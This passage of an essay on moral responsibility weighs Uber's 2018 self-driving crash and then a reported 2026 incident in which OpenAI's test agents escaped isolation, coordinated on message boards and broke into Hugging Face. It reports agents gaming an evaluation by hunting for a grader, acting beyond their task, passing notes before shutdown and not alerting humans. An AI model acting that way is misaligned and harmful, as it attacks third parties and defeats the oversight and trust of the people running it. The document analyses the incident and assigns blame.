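The uncertainty about the car was almost certainly subjective. Its response followed from the sensor data and from rules that engineers could have read beforehand. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, so the outcome depended on the design. Only a replay with the original software could show whether the same data would always have produced the same labels. If the labels had varied, the most likely causes would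 be timing or rounding. Even if real chance had been involved, Uber's managers would have deserved the same, for the reasons robots A and B illustrate.

The car didn't decide anything either. It acted on a false representation of Herzberg, and List's two counterfactuals may well be true of that representation, as they are of a chess program's. But the table and the braking rules explain what the car did at least as well as saying it made a choice. Engineers had decided long before the crash to hold back the brakes in every emergency, which is the part of the car's behaviour that looks most like a decision.

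Vasquez's choice does not relieve Uber of responsibility under Hart and Honoré's rule, because she did not mean to exploit the danger Uber had created. Her lapse was also easy to foresee. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation and are more likely to miss rare failures than frequent ones.

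Vasquez was at fault because watching the road was her job and she knew the rule about phones. The investigation established facts that put Uber at fault too. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this, yet it tested software that could not anticipate such people. In autumn 2017 it cut each car's crew from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the videos.

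Uber could have taken better precautions. After the crash, it changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, put a second person back in each car and installed a device that chimes when the driver looks away. Later improvements don't prove earlier carelessness, but none of these was unusual. They guard against hitting a pedestrian in the road, so Herzberg's death falls within the risk that made Uber's conduct careless. Her crossing broke Arizona law, and the NTSB thought that drugs had possibly impaired her judgement, but Uber still had to plan for pedestrians who cross where they shouldn't.

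Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. But prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. No criminal court has tested whether Uber was negligent, so the judgement that it was is a moral one.

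The verdict on Vasquez would change if she had been watching the road and Herzberg had stepped out from behind something at the last moment. Uber would deserve less blame if it had checked the videos regularly and Vasquez had hidden her phone from the camera. It would deserve more if managers had estimated the risk of using a single operator, found it unjustified and gone ahead anyway, since that would be recklessness. Without such findings, Vasquez and Uber were both at fault, and the car's autonomy doesn't excuse either of them.

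### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to communicate and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

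They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents apparently wanted a passing score. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises can't be solved in the intended way. Agents given such exercises worked out the answers by other means, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they searched for information about the grader. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labelled 97 as wanting information about the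 grader or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Many had more than one motive, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and published a technical report in August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company traced the activity leading up to the attack back to May and placed its peak between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). OpenAI also said that, without proper safeguards, agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Acting without human direction is close to what Königs means by autonomy. If everyone at OpenAI had taken due care, this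 incident would therefore be a far stronger candidate for a responsibility gap than Herzberg's death.

### Whether the agents decided anything

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the agents to find out whether their behaviour was objectively uncertain. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and said that even its own researchers could not query it. The agents also influenced one another and depended on outside servers, whose exact state nobody could restore. If the agents' randomness came from ordinary pseudorandom sampling, the uncertainty about each agent was subjective.

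The scale of the test makes the answer less important, just as the size of the grocery chain's fleet made a collision within the year likely. If each of 10,000 agents independently had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to communicate, the probability that none would find one would be about 0.00005. These figures are invented, but the real agents set up at least two separate message boards within hours of each other. Of the 533 agents that had been using the main board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack.

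The agents' coordinated behaviour is much better evidence of a decision than the car's changing labels. Both acted on false representations, since the car took Herzberg for a vehicle in the next lane and the agents believed in a grader that did not exist. But the car could do little in response except keep going or steer around her, whereas the agents spent days making plans based on their false belief. They divided up the work, passed on notes when they were about to be shut down, and changed direction when they found something more promising. It is hard to explain why they attacked Hugging Face without mentioning what they believed and wanted, and List treats that difficulty as evidence of agency.

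Some transcripts also show agents comparing options. One agent put the chance that a planned trick would help below 5% and the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20%, and removed the trick minutes before submitting. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset, but dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulation of a real person. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Most took part, even though many had noted that it was outside their task. One of them wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

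The written reasoning may not have caused the behaviour. The investigators also relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they warn that it may have made the agents seem more coordinated than they were. Many agents joined with little deliberation. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught them to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain their joining as well as any choice does.

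OpenAI could settle some of this by rerunning the exercises and truthfully telling the agents that nobody would check how they had found their answers. If the false belief was driving their interest in Hugging Face, that interest should then disappear. The transcripts contain weaker evidence of the same kind. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible exercises, and one leading coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found nothing there connected to its task.

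A libertarian would still want to know whether an agent that joined could have refused in exactly the same state. The agent that stayed out does not show that it could, because that agent had read different messages and may have been in a different state. On List's account, what matters is whether refusing was compatible with the agent's beliefs and goals. The hesitation in some transcripts suggests that it was for some agents.

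### Whether a decision would help OpenAI

Even if the agents did decide to attack, OpenAI's position is no better than that of robot C's operator. If the agents themselves could be blamed, OpenAI would still be to blame for any carelessness in how it contained them.

If the agents made a decision, that may even make OpenAI's position worse, because actions taken for reasons are easier to foresee. Nobody could have predicted from the car's aims that it would mistake Herzberg for a bicycle. But anyone who gives a capable agent an impossible exercise and a strong drive to pass it should expect it to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI didn't need to foresee that the agents would pick Hugging Face, just as the grocery chain didn't need to foresee which pedestrian its robot would hit.

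There had also been public warnings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But the attack surprised well-informed people. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that it felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident". Although the scale and organisation of the attack were probably hard to foresee, it was foreseeable that agents would try to get around their restrictions.

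### What OpenAI knew before the attack

The strongest evidence of carelessness comes from the weeks before the attack. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to an internal service that the test agents shared, where agents were already leaving messages for one another. On 4 July their activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI started a security investigation, paused some evaluations and replaced the service with a fresh copy. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating through the same kind of service again.

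OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally limit GPT-5.6 Sol's help with hacking. This is reasonable in a test of hacking ability, but it makes isolation more important. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not investigate this.

These events make negligence likely but don't establish it, because the published record does not show what the people who approved the restart knew. They may have read the agents' messages, or seen only an overloaded service and a security flaw they thought they had fixed. METR's investigation did not cover the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions.

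California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has made extensive efforts to understand and address the problem. But if every major lab has identified the problem, the risk is hard to call unforeseeable.

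IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported in mid-November that no court had ruled on the claims. The main points have different standing:

| Point | Standing |
| --- | --- |
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | Established by METR from transcripts and messages |
| Agents had used improvised message boards in training since May | OpenAI's own account, which METR did not check |
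| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's reports to the attorney general, as the complaint describes them |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping | Alleged |
| OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing | Alleged |

IBTimes UK explains that the figure of 80 counts cases that the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Only cases that OpenAI knew about before the restart on 7 July could have warned the people who approved it.

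The state bases its case on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law. A ruling against OpenAI would establish that the company broke the law, but not necessarily that any particular person deserves blame. Evidence that emerges during the case, especially messages sent between 4 and 7 July, may be more useful to an assessor than the ruling.

European regulators are also looking into the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission before making their incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or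 in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

One obstacle is that the EU's AI Act exempts research. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This would be a sensible moral line too. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so OpenAI owed it the same care whether or not the test counted as research.

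### What would change the verdict on OpenAI

If the people who approved the restart knew that agents could still contact one another and had no good reason to go ahead, they were reckless. If they didn't know about the messages but would have found them by reading a sample of transcripts, they were negligent. They would be close to blameless if they had looked for such messages, had good reason to think that the new service kept the agents apart, and had people watching who could stop the test. The agents kept communicating from 8 July until the attack ended on 13 July, so any monitoring either missed the messages or did not lead anyone to stop the agents in time.

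Evidence that a person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face would change the case more, because the agents would then have been carrying out someone's plan. Evidence that the agents' sampling used a truly random process would not change how much OpenAI was at fault.

If the evidence clears everyone at OpenAI, this is a case of blameless ignorance, like the injury at the garden gate. Hugging Face could still demand an account, because OpenAI launched the agents and had a duty to keep them out of other companies' systems. OpenAI has given part of that account by publishing its report and letting outsiders read the transcripts, but it still has to explain why it restarted the test on 7 July.
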